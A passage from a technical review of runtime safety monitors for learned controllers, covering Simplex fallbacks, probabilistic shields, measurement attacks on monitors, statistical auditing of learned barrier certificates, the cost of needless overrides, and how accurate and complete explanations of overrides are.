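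A classic Simplex system has no stored plan to follow if a check finishes late. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* describes a design that analyses several fallbacks in advance and constructs their safe regions during operation. Constructing the regions took 0.0281 ms on average in a control period of 50 ms, but the proof depends on the worst case, which was 4.13 ms, almost 150 times longer.

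*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) compares each action with the safest one available instead of with a fixed limit, so the shield never forbids every action. If the safest action has a 40% risk and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, the shield allows any action with a risk of up to 45%. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a fixed limit when at least one action meets it. When none does, it allows the action closest to the limit and any others of similar risk. Both designs always leave the agent at least one action, but when every action is risky, the allowed risk can be far above what the designer wanted.

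### A learned rule that misses a dangerous band

A success rate such as the 72% that Peddi and Bezzo measured applies to situations like those in the test, and may not reveal a monitor's errors in others. As an invented example, take the braking vehicle from the section on Simplex. At 10 m/s it needs a gap of 11.41 m, because its controller might accelerate until the next check. Suppose a monitor has learned the rule "override if the gap is below 11 m" from recordings.

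When the vehicle is between 11 and 11.41 m from the obstacle, this rule leaves the learned controller in command, and one more period of full acceleration would make a collision unavoidable. From 11.2 m, for example, the vehicle would end the period 10.19 m from the obstacle, travelling at 10.2 m/s. It would need 10.40 m to stop, so it would hit the obstacle at about 1.5 m/s.

The software could have learned this rule from accurate recordings. If the controller held a steady 10 m/s in every recording, the vehicle covered 1 m before the next check and then needed 10 m to stop. A cut-off of 11 m therefore separates the safe recordings from the unsafe ones without error, and it would also pass tests on new data from the same controller.

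If the controller does sometimes accelerate, a test could easily miss the problem. The vehicle travels 1 m between checks, so a check falls inside the band in about 41% of approaches. Suppose that in one approach out of 1,000, the controller accelerates fully at the last check before the rule would act. Then about one approach in 2,400 ends in a collision, and a test of 1,000 approaches would show no collisions about two times out of three. With 95% confidence, a test with no collisions rules out only collision rates above about one in 330.

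Retraining could also make the controller accelerate more often. The earlier test would then no longer apply, but the 11.41 m condition would still hold.

### When an attacker controls the measurements

In that example the proof is clearly better than the learned rule, but it assumes the monitor has the correct gap and speed. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, examines what happens when an attacker controls some of the measurements. The setting is a mobile phone network in which a learned controller manages the load on each cell (the area one base station serves). Many of the measurements come from handsets, and an attacker can easily obtain a handset.

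Let q be the number of measurement channels the attacker can corrupt. Al-Eryani calls the network 2q-sparse observable if the remaining channels still determine its state after the removal of any 2q of them. The main theorem concerns a monitor that overrides the controller only after the state has left a set trigger region. Without measurement noise or delays, this monitor can guarantee safety if and only if the network is 2q-sparse observable. (The "only if" part also requires that the learned controller can reach the states the attack would conceal.)

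To see why the number is 2q and not q, consider a vehicle with two rangefinders, one of which may be corrupted. If they read 9 m and 15 m, the monitor cannot determine which is right. With a third rangefinder, the two uncorrupted ones agree. Protecting against one corrupted sensor therefore takes three sensors, so that if any two were removed, the remaining one would be enough to measure the distance.

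Al-Eryani simulated a ring of six cells with six handset channels and two trusted counters inside the base stations. This network can withstand one corrupted channel, and the attacker corrupted two. One monitor settled on a single state that fitted the measurements, and the attacker could choose which state that was. A deviation of 1 from the target load counted as an overload. The monitor's estimate of the deviation fell below 0.1 while the true value rose to 52.9, and it never overrode the controller.

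Another monitor checked every state consistent with the measurements and handed control to the fallback if any of them was outside the trigger region. It kept the deviation below 0.6. This rule preserves safety even when the network is not 2q-sparse observable, but the attacker can then force the fallback to take over at will, and the network loses the benefit of the learned controller.

The switching condition can be made easier to evaluate. The monitor has to determine only whether the network is safe, not its complete state. When the safety requirement covered the total load instead of the load in every cell, the network could withstand three corrupted channels instead of one. Adding a third trusted counter had a larger effect. The three counters determined the state on their own, so all six handset channels could be corrupt. Al-Eryani cautions that these numbers come from one small network,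 and the analysis uses a simplified linear model.

A guarantee can also be false because the model is inaccurate, even if the theorem behind it is valid. When Al-Eryani estimated the model from 400 samples, an error of only 0.14% made the standard test give three as the number of corrupted channels the network could withstand, when the true number was one.

An attacker can also create real load without falsifying anything. In a separate simulation, the monitor received correct measurements and switched to the fallback correctly. The fallback kept the network safe with two extra sessions per period but failed with five.

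Learned monitors are no better protected against corrupted measurements. The attack makes a safe course and an unsafe one produce identical measurements, so no monitor that relies on those measurements alone can tell the two courses apart.

### Auditing a learned certificate during operation

Learned monitors do, however, avoid some of the other assumptions, such as an accurate model of the machine. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, argue that an absolute guarantee against failure is infeasible in practice because the environment is too uncertain. They propose a statistical guarantee of the form

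P(err ≤ ε) > 1 − δ,

which means that the error rate is at most ε with confidence above 1 − δ. Their monitor would group a network's past decisions by similarity and accept a new decision only if it resembles a group of correct ones. They leave the derivation of the overall bound to future work. A bound of this kind also depends on new situations following the same pattern as the recorded ones, which is the assumption that failed in the braking example.

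Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, test a learned guarantee while the machine is running. A barrier certificate is a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, the expected value of B at the next step is no higher than its current value.

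If all three hold, the probability that a machine starting in state x₀ ever becomes unsafe is at most B(x₀). For example, if B starts at 0.05, its average over many runs can never exceed 0.05, so it can reach 1 in at most 5% of those runs.

The third condition may be false if the software learned B from too little data, or may become false if the machine or its surroundings change. To detect this, the monitor gathers evidence by betting against the condition, much as in Learn then Bet. Let δ_s be the change in B at step s, and let λ_s be the size of the bet, which the monitor chooses from earlier steps only. The evidence after t steps is

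M_t = product over s = 1, …, t of (1 + λ_s δ_s).

The monitor raises an alarm when M_t reaches 1/α. If the certificate is valid, the bets do not increase M_t on average, so the probability of an alarm at any point in the run is at most α. The test is called anytime-valid because this limit holds even when the monitor checks the evidence after every step. The test needs no calibration runs.

The size of the bets affects how quickly the monitor detects a problem. If λ is always 1 divided by the current value of B, then M_t is the current value divided by the starting value. With α = 0.05, B must rise twentyfold to trigger an alarm. A run that starts at 0.02 triggers it at 0.4, but a run that starts at 0.2 must reach 4, and the machine may be unsafe long before then. Cao and colleagues therefore adapt the bets to recent changes in B.

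In simulations with valid certificates and α = 0.05, the adaptive monitor's alarm rate did not exceed 0.9% for any of 1,000 starting states. When Cao and colleagues added a disturbance that invalidated one of the certificates, the alarm rate rose above 5% for 82% of the starting states.

Another test of the method used a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The test introduced faults such as rotated commands and a constant push on the hand. Without intervention, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 runs. With alarms triggering a protective stop, it left in 19. In some of the failures, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had gathered enough evidence. The monitoring took 0.43 ms per step.

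For this test, Cao and colleagues lowered the alarm threshold early in each run. By their formula, this raises the limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. The arm left the workspace in 19 runs, compared with 40 under the standard threshold, so the better result came with a weaker guarantee.

The guarantee also limits only false alarms, not missed ones, so a run without an alarm may still be unsafe. The audit can show that a learned certificate should no longer be trusted, but it does not prove that the machine will stay safe.

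### The cost of needless overrides

An alarm can be correct about the certificate and still cause an unnecessary override. In the simulation with the added disturbance, the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs at one threshold setting, but none became unsafe. The robot arm's monitor raised an alarm in 137 runs, although the arm would have left the workspace in only 83, so at least 54 of the stops were not needed to keep it inside. The stops only reduced the number of runs in which the arm completed its task from 12 to 10, because the faults had already ruined most of the runs.

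Stops have a higher cost when the controller usually succeeds. *RESCUE* (2026) compares monitors for vision-language-action models with never intervening. In its two main tests with strong controllers, it found no evidence that any monitor had a lower cost than never intervening. When the researchers chose alarm thresholds to minimise cost, the chosen threshold produced no alarms on new data in five of eight configurations. Replacing the immediate stop and reset with a scripted recovery movement reduced the excess cost by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4, but no monitor was shown to be worth using in the two main tests.

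Suppose an override causes a loss c and, with probability p, prevents a failure that would have caused a loss L. Overriding reduces the average loss only if pL > c. In the false-alarm example from the first section, 18 of 67 overrides were justified, so the loss from a failure has to be at least 3.7 times the loss from an override. A collision with a person easily meets that condition, but a dropped bowl may not.

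Monitors that predict from a model also override controllers needlessly. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures these overrides on fault-free simulated drives. With predictions four steps ahead, the false-rejection rate was 8% and the fallback took control an average of 1.5 times per drive. With eight steps, these figures were 2% and 0.33. The reported averages could all come from as few as six drives per setting, so chance could explain much of the difference.

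Some needless overrides are unavoidable even with a perfect model. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) proves that no shield can both enforce a limit on an agent's total risk and leave alone every agent that stays within the limit. Suppose the limit is 10%, and the wind pushes a drone left or right with equal probability. Each side has a safe route and a shortcut with a 16% risk of a crash. A drone that would take the shortcut on only one side has a total risk of 8%, and one that would take it on either side has a total risk of 16%. Once the drone is on the left, the shield cannot determine what it would have done on the right. To enforce the limit, the shield has to block at least one shortcut, so it will override some drones whose total risk was within the limit.

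### Combining the two families

The braking vehicle could use both rules and override the controller when either condition is met. The 11.41 m condition covers the dangerous band and keeps the proof valid. The learned rule can add overrides, but it must not be able to cancel one that the proof requires.

These additional overrides happen earlier than necessary. At 8 m/s, the proven condition requires a gap of only 7.53 m, but the learned rule would intervene almost 3.5 m sooner. The designer could make these early interventions less disruptive by limiting the learned rule to gentle slowing, which the proof already covers, and leaving full braking to the verified fallback.

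Another combination builds a shield from a learned model. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the shield as the agent gathers data, so it doesn't need a complete model at the start. However, exploration can conflict with safety, because the agent may have to try actions that the current shield forbids in order to improve the model. The data also limit how reliable the shield can be.

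The anytime-valid audit could also trigger a verified fallback, but its alarm may come after the machine has left the recoverable region, as the robot arm's fastest failures show. To preserve the Simplex guarantee, a designer therefore has to keep the ordinary switching condition and add the audit's alarm as another trigger.

Bensalem and colleagues recommend monitoring both the learned components and the system as a whole, which could prevent some needless overrides. If a vision network misidentifies an object, the system can ignore the component's alarm when the mistake doesn't affect the control decision and switch to a simpler controller when it does.

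## When is an explanation of an override accurate, and when is it complete?

A monitor can override a controller at the right moment even if the explanation given for the override is false or useless. Proofs and success rates apply to the override, so the explanation needs separate tests. People usually ask whether an explanation is accurate and complete, but each word has more than one meaning.

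Suppose the braking vehicle is moving at 10 m/s, 11.3 m from the obstacle, and the learned controller has proposed only to hold its speed. The decision module requires a gap of 11.41 m at that speed, so the fallback takes over.

### Five questions about one override

Someone who asks why the monitor overrode the controller may want the answer to any of five questions.

| Question | Answer for the braking vehicle |
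|---|---|
| What triggered the override? | The gap was 11.3 m, and the rule requires 11.41 m at 10 m/s. |
| Why was the proposed action unsafe? | It was safe. Holding speed until the next check would have left 10.3 m, and the vehicle can stop in 10 m. |
| Why did the monitor choose this replacement? | This fallback can only brake. It stops the vehicle 1.3 m from the obstacle. |
| Why did the controller propose its action? | The monitor has no information about this. |
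| What would have avoided the override? | At this check, a speed of 9.94 m/s or less, or a gap of at least 11.42 m. |

The coverage of an explanation is how many of these questions it answers. An explanation that gives only the trigger can be true and still mislead. Most people who read "the gap was too short" would assume that the controller was about to do something dangerous. Here the controller's command was safe, and the monitor intervened because its rule assumes the worst command the controller could issue. If the controller had commanded full acceleration, the explanation would have been the same, but the command would have been unsafe, because the vehicle would have reached 10.2 m/s with 10.29 m left, about 11 cm less than it would have needed to stop.

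Whether a slightly lower speed would have prevented the override depends on how far ahead one looks. At 9.9 m/s the required gap is 11.20 m, so the monitor would not have switched at 11.3 m. But if the controller had then held 9.9 m/s, the gap would have been 10.31 m a tenth of a second later, and the fallback would have taken over then. The controller could have avoided an override only by starting to brake on its own, so training it to approach obstacles at 9.9 m/s instead of 10 would help very little.

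### True of the monitor or true of the world

An explanation is accurate about the monitor if everything in it is true of the calculation that produced the override. It is accurate about the world if everything in it is true of the machine and its surroundings. When the monitor's model is wrong, an explanation can be accurate in one sense but not the other.

On the wet road from the section on Simplex, where the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the required gap at 10 m/s is 1.01 + 10.2²/8 = 14.0 m, but the decision module still uses 11.41 m. If it overrides at 11.3 m, it does so 2.7 m too late to prevent a collision. An explanation that the vehicle needs 11.41 m to be sure of stopping and has only 11.3 m would correctly describe why the monitor intervened, but would understate the gap needed on the wet road.

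The counterfactual has the same weakness. At 9.9 m/s the monitor would indeed not have overridden the learned controller, but a vehicle at that speed needs 12.25 m to stop on this road, so it could no longer have avoided the collision.

After an accident, it is easy to make the opposite mistake and attribute the override to a real condition that played no part in it. An investigator who finds a wet road might write that the fallback took over because the road was slippery. But the monitor does not measure grip and would have switched at the same gap on a dry road. Anyone who believed this explanation would wrongly expect the monitor to switch earlier on other wet roads.

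An engineer can check whether an explanation accurately describes the monitor's decision by running the decision module again on the logged inputs. Checking whether the explanation accurately describes the world requires a measurement that the monitor did not use, such as a brake test on the same surface.

It helps to state the assumption along with the reason, as in "the vehicle needs 11.41 m if its brakes deliver 5 m/s²." That statement remains true on a wet road, and the reader can see what to check. Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, propose something similar for telecommunications networks, where several automatic controllers share the same resources. Their design links each decision to the assumptions it depends on and monitors for changes that invalidate them. It is an initial architecture, and they list experimental evaluation among the open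 problems.

### When the stated facts are enough

An explanation is sufficient if the facts it states guarantee the decision, whatever the values of everything it leaves out. On a dry road, "the gap was below 12 m" may be true of both the monitor and the world, but it doesn't explain the override, because the monitor does not switch at 10 m/s with a gap of 11.8 m.

The explanation "The speed was at least 10 m/s and the gap at most 11.41 m" is sufficient because the required gap grows with speed and is always above 11.41 m at 10 m/s or more. It is also minimal, meaning that dropping either fact would make it insufficient. It would then cover a vehicle at 5 m/s, which needs a gap of only 3.21 m, if the speed were dropped, or a vehicle on an empty road if the gap were dropped.

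The same override can have several minimal explanations. "Speed of at least 9.95 m/s and gap of at most 11.3 m" is also sufficient and minimal. It covers a vehicle at 9.96 m/s with a gap of 11.2 m, which the other statement does not cover, but it excludes one at 10 m/s with a gap of 11.4 m. Only the full switching condition covers every case.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, give exact definitions that apply to any classifier. Let v be the list of observed values, κ(x) the decision for a list of values x, and c = κ(v) the decision actually made. An abductive explanation answers "why?". It is a set X of quantities such that

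κ(x) = c for every x that agrees with v on X,

and no quantity can leave X without breaking this condition. A contrastive explanation answers "why not something else?". It is a set Y of quantities such that

κ(x) ≠ c for some x that agrees with v on everything outside Y,

and again no quantity can leave Y.

For the braking vehicle, the only abductive explanation is speed and gap together. The two contrastive explanations are speed alone and gap alone, because a change in either could have prevented the switch.

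Every abductive explanation shares at least one quantity with every contrastive explanation. An engineer who has the complete list of one kind can therefore work out the other.

A different monitor might stop a robot if a person is closer than 1 m or if the robot is moving faster than 2 m/s. Suppose the person is 0.8 m away and the robot is moving at 2.5 m/s, so both conditions hold. The stop then has two abductive explanations, distance alone and speed alone, and a single contrastive explanation that contains both. "The person was closer than 1 m" is true, sufficient and minimal. But if an engineer responds by keeping the robot further from people, the monitor will stop it again because of its speed.

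### Redundant tests in decision trees

Every answer from a decision tree comes with the tests that led to it, which can serve as an explanation. These tests are always sufficient, because any case that gives the same results reaches the same leaf, but they are often not minimal.

Suppose a tree for the robot above tests the distance first, then tests the speed if the person is at least 1 m away. For a robot moving at 2.5 m/s with a person 3 m away, the path is "at least 1 m away and faster than 2 m/s". The distance is redundant, because the monitor stops any robot moving faster than 2 m/s. A reader could conclude that the robot stopped partly because it was far from the person.

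Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, give an example from a well-known teaching dataset about whether the weather suits tennis. On a humid, overcast day, the decision tree's path includes both humidity and outlook, although an overcast outlook alone is enough for the answer "yes".

Choosing a better tree does not always solve the problem. Suppose a monitor has to stop the machine if any of m independent conditions is true. A tree has to test the conditions one after another, so whatever the order, the longest path to a stop contains m − 1 tests that came out "no" and a last one that came out "yes". The last test is enough to explain the stop, so with ten conditions, the path can be ten times as long as the explanation needs to be.

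Software can remove the redundant tests afterwards. It compares the path with every path that leads to a different answer and, for each one, lists the quantities on which the two conflict. The explanation has to keep at least one quantity from each list. In the robot example, the only path that lets the robot continue requires a distance of at least 1 m and a speed of at most 2 m/s. That path conflicts with the actual path only on speed, so the software keeps the speed and drops the distance.

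Izza and colleagues measured how common redundancy is in decision trees that two programs, Interpretable AI and ITI, learned from 67 public datasets. Interpretable AI is designed to produce readable trees, and the researchers limited its trees to six levels of tests. On average, 32.1% of the paths in these trees contained at least one redundant quantity. The figure was 46.9% for ITI, which produced deeper trees on average.

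Redundancy also appeared in trees that other researchers had optimised for accuracy and small size. In the few published examples of these "optimal sparse" trees, between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant. One tree, for tic-tac-toe, has a path that tests five squares when two of them are enough to determine the answer.

The datasets cover subjects such as lending and heart disease, so the percentages may not apply to safety monitors. A very small tree has less room for redundancy. Even so, the results are a good reason to check a path for redundancy before showing it as an explanation, especially since the check is fast. Removing the redundancy from an entire Interpretable AI tree took 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 70 seconds to train it.

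The standard check can miss conditions that are redundant for physical reasons. Peddi and Bezzo's robot records both the distance to a person and how far ahead the person is. If a path requires a distance below 2 m and a position less than 3 m ahead, the second condition adds nothing, because nobody within 2 m of the robot can be 3 m or more ahead of it. But abductive explanations are defined over every combination of values, including impossible ones, so the check may keep both conditions. One of the algorithms by Izza and colleagues can use rules that exclude impossible combinations, but someone has to supply those rules.

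### Verdicts that come with a proof

The explanations so far concern decisions based on values at a single moment. Many safety rules also depend on the order and timing of events, such as the water-tank requirement that the level recover before a deadline. Metric temporal logic is a formal language for such rules. *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic*, by Lima, Herasimau and colleagues, describes a monitor that reads a stream of events and gives a proof with each verdict.

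One of the language's operators is "since". The formula α S[l,r] β is true now if β was true at some moment between l and r time units ago and α has been true ever since. It can be false for three reasons:

- β was false throughout the permitted period.
- α became false at some point, which rules out every earlier occurrence of β, and β was false from that point until the end of the period.
- The permitted period lies before the recording began.

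The proof system has a rule for each of these cases and similar rules for the other operators. A proof is a tree that breaks the verdict into simpler and simpler claims until it reaches recorded facts, such as "the door was open at this reading".

Lima and colleagues give the example formula a S[1,2] (b ∧ c), where S means "since" and ∧ means "and". Suppose a means that a door is shut, b that a robot's path is clear, and c that its brakes are ready. If the robot may move only when the formula holds, then its path must have been clear and its brakes ready at some moment between one and two seconds ago, and the door must have stayed shut since.

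| Reading | Time | Door shut | Path clear | Brakes ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 s | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 3 s | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | 3 s | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | 3 s | No | No | No |
| 5 | 3 s | Yes | No | No |
| 6 | 4 s | Yes | No | No |

At reading 6, the permitted period contains readings 2 to 5, and the robot may not move. One proof of this uses the brakes, which were not ready at any of those four readings. Another uses the open door at reading 4 to rule out readings 2 and 3, and the blocked path at readings 4 and 5 to rule out those two. Lima and colleagues measure the size of a proof by counting the rules it applies. The proof about the brakes has size 9, and the one about the door and path has size 6. Their monitor outputs a proof of the smallest possible size because small proofs tend to be easier to understand.

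In this case the longer proof may be easier to understand, since it can be summed up as "the brakes were never ready". The shorter proof is also a poor guide to what would have avoided the problem. If the door had stayed shut and the path had been clear at every reading, the robot still could not have moved, because the brakes were not ready. Fixing only the brakes would not have helped either, because the open door would still have ruled out readings 2 and 3, and the path was not clear at readings 4 and 5. A proof of a violation shows what triggered it, but an engineer needs a separate analysis to find a change that would have prevented the violation.

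Lima and colleagues prove that their system is sound, meaning that a proof of a verdict exists only if the verdict is correct for the recorded events, and complete, meaning that every correct verdict has a proof. "Complete" here describes the proof system as a whole and does not mean that a proof answers all five questions about an override. A system can be sound and complete without explaining why the controller proposed an action or why the monitor chose a particular replacement.

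The proofs also reduce how much software a user has to trust. Lima and colleagues wrote a separate proof checker and verified it with the theorem prover Isabelle, but they did not verify the complicated program that finds the proofs. If the checker accepts a proof, the verdict is correct for the recorded events even if the program that found the proof contains errors. The checker does not establish that a proof is as small as possible, so the researchers tested this by comparing proof sizes with those from a slower monitor that they had verified.

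When a rule refers to future events, such a monitor may have to wait for them before it can give a verdict, which could be too late for an override. The proof would still be useful to an investigator afterwards.

In the original system, each event is a set of simple facts that are either true or false. In *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel extend the approach to events that carry data, so that a rule can refer to a particular robot or door. Their tool for such rules, described in *WhyMon*, has a verified checker and a graphical interface for exploring the explanations.

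For the braking vehicle, a proof in the original system could begin with the recorded fact that the gap was too short. It would not include the calculation of 11.41 m, so an engineer would have to justify that figure separately. The checker also does not verify the recorded facts. If a faulty switch reports an open door as shut, the checker will accept a proof that relies on the door being shut.

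## How accurate and complete are the explanations that existing monitors give?

The rule for the braking vehicle is a single inequality, so a reader can check any explanation of its overrides with simple arithmetic. Published monitors use rules ranging from a similar inequality to a lookup table with 232,216 entries. Even the most careful explanations of these monitors contain conditions that are redundant, true only of the model, or misprinted.

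### The failed condition in a Simplex system

In a Simplex system, the exact reason for an override is that the switching condition failed. When the condition is a formula, the logged values are enough to explain the override. In NASA's example of two drones flying towards each other, the fallback takes over when they are 155 m apart if the monitor checks every half second.

Slowing down would not have prevented the override, because the formula uses the drones' maximum speed, not their current speed. The monitor would still have taken over at 155 m if the learned controller had slowed from 15 to 10 m/s. An explanation that the drones were "too close for their speed" would therefore misdescribe the monitor, though it sounds plausible.

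For most machines, no single formula describes the recoverable region. A quadrotor's state usually consists of 12 numbers, so even a simple box around its reachable states needs 24 limits, and the analysis produces a long series of such boxes. In one test of the adaptive Simplex design by Maderbacher and colleagues, the software extended the recoverable region of a simulated racing car 2,945 times. By the end of that test, the exact reason for an override was too complicated for anyone to use: the car's next state lay outside the original region and every extension, and a further proof had failed.

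An engineer can instead ask for a witness, a single predicted state that breaks the condition. When Black-Box Simplex checks a plan for fifteen aircraft, it must consider 105 pairs, but one unsafe pair is enough to reject the plan. A sufficient reason would be "Aircraft 4 and 9 would pass 1,400 feet apart in 22 seconds", which anyone could follow.

A witness is less reliable when the software overestimates the set of states the machine can reach, because the witness may then be a state that the machine could never enter, even according to the model. The failed proof has a similar weakness. It shows only that the software could not prove the fallback would work, so an accurate explanation would call the state "not proven recoverable" instead of "unrecoverable".

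The choice of replacement needs little explanation when a monitor has only one fallback. For a monitor that makes the smallest safe change to the command, like one described in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), the explanation would also have to identify the limit that ruled out a smaller change.

### Three levels of explanation for a shield

A shield is usually stored as a table that lists the allowed actions for every state. The table determines each override exactly but gives no reason for it. Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add reasons in the form of three kinds of tree. They start from a shield with a risk limit ε, as described earlier, and sort the states of the model into four categories:

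- Safe: every action has a risk of at most ε.
- Critical: some actions are within the limit and others exceed it.
- Dangerous: every action exceeds the limit, but the machine has not yet broken the safety rule.
- Unsafe: the machine has already broken the rule.

In a dangerous state the shield allows only the least risky action, and in an unsafe state it allows none.

These names describe a state's relation to the limit, not how likely an accident is. With ε = 0.075, a state is dangerous whether its best action has a 7.6% risk or a 99% risk. If the designer raised ε to 0.1, the first state would become safe or critical even though the machine had not changed.

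Rieder and colleagues illustrate the three levels with a vehicle at position 3 and an object at position 7, so they are 4 m apart. A human operator asks why the vehicle is not allowed to keep its speed.

The Level 1 tree classifies states. It puts this one in the critical category because the distance is between 3 and 10 m. Each critical or dangerous leaf of the Level 1 tree has its own Level 2 tree, which classifies actions. Here, the Level 2 tree allows only braking because the distance is less than 5 m. Above 5 m, it would also have allowed the vehicle to keep its speed.

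The Level 3 tree shows the consequences of a forbidden action. If the vehicle kept its speed, it would be at position 5 at the next step, and even if it then braked, it would reach the object within two more steps.

Together, these trees cover more than the trigger. Level 3 explains why the forbidden action was unsafe, and the other branches of Level 2 show which circumstances would have made it acceptable. The reader still has to remove some redundancy. Level 1 gives a distance between 3 and 10 m and Level 2 gives one below 5 m, so the 10 m limit adds nothing to the explanation of why only braking was allowed. Checking each tree separately would miss this, because the two limits are in different trees.

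### What a probability of 0.08 means

The Level 3 tree is harder to interpret when outcomes are partly random. Rieder and colleagues use Frozen Lake, a standard test in which an agent crosses a grid of slippery ice without falling into a hole. Each move has a 5% chance of sending the agent in a different direction. The shield has a limit of ε = 0.075 and doesn't restrict the number of steps.

At square (6,7), the shield forbids the agent to move north. To explain this, the software assumes that the agent moves north once and then always takes the safest available action. It lists the sequences of states that end in a hole, starting with the most probable, and stops when their total probability passes the limit of 0.075. Here the total is 0.08, which is enough to justify blocking the move.

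The true risk of moving north may be higher than 0.08, because the search stops as soon as it has enough evidence. Suppose one forbidden action can lead to disaster through two sequences, each with a probability of 5%, and another through eighteen such sequences, so that their risks are 10% and 90%. For both actions, the software would stop after two sequences and show a total of 10%. Each explanation is sufficient, but a reader who compared them would conclude that the two actions were equally risky.

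The figure is also low because it assumes cautious behaviour afterwards. An accurate summary of the explanation would be "at least an 8% risk, even if every later action is the safest available".

### Exact for the model

Rieder and colleagues train the Level 1 tree until every leaf contains states of only one category, so the tree classifies every state in the model correctly.

The model can still be wrong. The largest experiment used a simulated three-lane highway on which the learned agent could change its speed. The shield had a risk limit of zero, yet a few crashes occurred during training, which Rieder and colleagues attribute to inaccuracies in the model. The Level 1 tree could have classified the state before such a crash as safe and given a reason entirely faithful to the shield.

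Readers can also misunderstand what the conditions mean. To keep the trees small, an engineer can supply extra quantities for them to test. In a two-lane version of the highway, one of these indicates whether the car is "next to" another vehicle, defined as whether that vehicle will be within 20 m after the next step. If the car gains 4 m per step on the other vehicle, the two count as "next to" each other when that vehicle is between 24 m ahead of the car and 16 m behind it.

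Another quantity is the distance to the vehicle in the car's own lane. The model has no other vehicle in the left lane, so the software sets this distance to 100 when the car is there. The tree then uses a large distance as a sign that the car is in the left lane, from which it must not move right. Read literally, the explanation is that the car may not change lanes because the vehicle in front is far away. This accurately describes the test in the tree, even though there is no vehicle in front.

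Units cause a similar problem in an experiment on aircraft taxiing, based on the Boeing system described earlier. The main text of the paper limits the aircraft's deviation from the centreline to 0.8 m, while the appendix gives the limit as 80 decimetres, or 8 m. The appendix also describes a test that compares a distance with 40 decimetres, which should probably be 40 cm if the limit is really 0.8 m. Even if the tree classifies every state in the model correctly, an engineer reading the explanation could misjudge distances on the runway by a factor of ten.

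### What tree size measures

Rieder and colleagues measure a shield's explainability by counting the nodes in its trees. They compare the original table, a single decision tree for the whole shield, and the two upper levels of their hierarchy. The last column below adds the Level 1 tree to an average Level 2 tree.

| Scenario | Entries in the table | Single tree | Level 1 | Level 2 (average) | Levels 1 and 2 together |
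|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 | 42 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 | 19.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 | 102.1 |
| Taxiing, first model | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 | 27 |
| Taxiing, second model | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 | 38 |

In three of the six rows, the two levels together are slightly larger than the single tree. (A tree of yes-or-no tests always has an odd number of nodes, so the 18 is probably a misprint, but either 17 or 19 would give the same conclusion.) The hierarchy clearly helps in the two scenarios with variable speed.

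Most of the reduction comes from replacing the table with a tree. For the largest highway, a single tree makes the shield about 418 times smaller, and splitting that tree into levels makes it about another five times smaller. The appendix gives different sizes for this scenario, just under 70 nodes for Level 1 and an average of 36 for Level 2, but the total is about the same.

The average tree size can also understate how complex the explanations are in practice. In the two-lane scenario with variable speed, one Level 2 tree has 81 nodes and the others are small. If an agent spends most of its time in situations that the large tree covers, that tree would be the explanation used most often. Rieder and colleagues plan to focus future explanations on the states that a trained agent visits frequently.

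The number of nodes is a poor guide to how much someone must read about a single override, because they follow only one path through the tree. A 555-node tree has 278 leaves, so a path contains about eight tests if the tree is evenly balanced. On the same assumption, a path has about five tests in the 57-node tree and four or five in a 45-node tree. Someone who reads both levels therefore follows nine or ten tests, slightly more than in the single tree. The hierarchy is more useful to someone who only needs to know the category, or who wants the whole rule for one type of situation.

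The quantities the engineer supplies also affect the size of the tree. Rieder and colleagues report that the largest Level 1 tree would shrink drastically if they added a quantity for a few special cases, such as moving into the right lane and braking behind the vehicle there. But a quantity can also hide the reasoning. If an engineer supplied "at least one action exceeds the risk limit", a three-node tree could separate safe states from all the others without explaining anything.

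Tree size also depends on the environment. On randomly generated Frozen Lake grids of up to 50 by 50 squares, all the trees stayed small when about 4% of the squares were holes. They were larger at 20%, because many squares were close to several holes and the critical squares were harder to separate from the dangerous ones.

Producing the explanations takes a modest amount of computation. A Level 2 tree for the largest highway took less than 3.6 seconds on average, which is too slow for a driver who needs the answer at once. But each Level 2 tree depends only on the Level 1 leaf, and a 57-node Level 1 tree has 29 leaves, so the software could prepare every Level 2 tree in advance in under two minutes.

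### Auditing the pedestrian robot's corrections

The rules that Peddi and Bezzo print for their robot are short enough to check by hand. In their 2021 worked example, two of the three corrections require a speed below 0.25 m/s, one for lane values below 0.5 and the other for lane values of 0.5 or above. Together they cover every lane, so they can be merged into "a speed below 0.25 m/s", and the lane is redundant as a reason why the robot would not interfere.

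A split whose two leaves give the same prediction may still matter to the robot's choice between corrections. Suppose that, at speeds below 0.25 m/s, 2 of the 20 recordings in the lower lanes (10%) and 4 of the 10 in the higher lanes (40%) ended in interference. Both leaves predict "not interfering", but the robot should prefer the lower lanes. The training software makes such a split because it separates the recordings better. An explanation of why the robot chose this correction would have to include the two percentages, which the printed rules omit.

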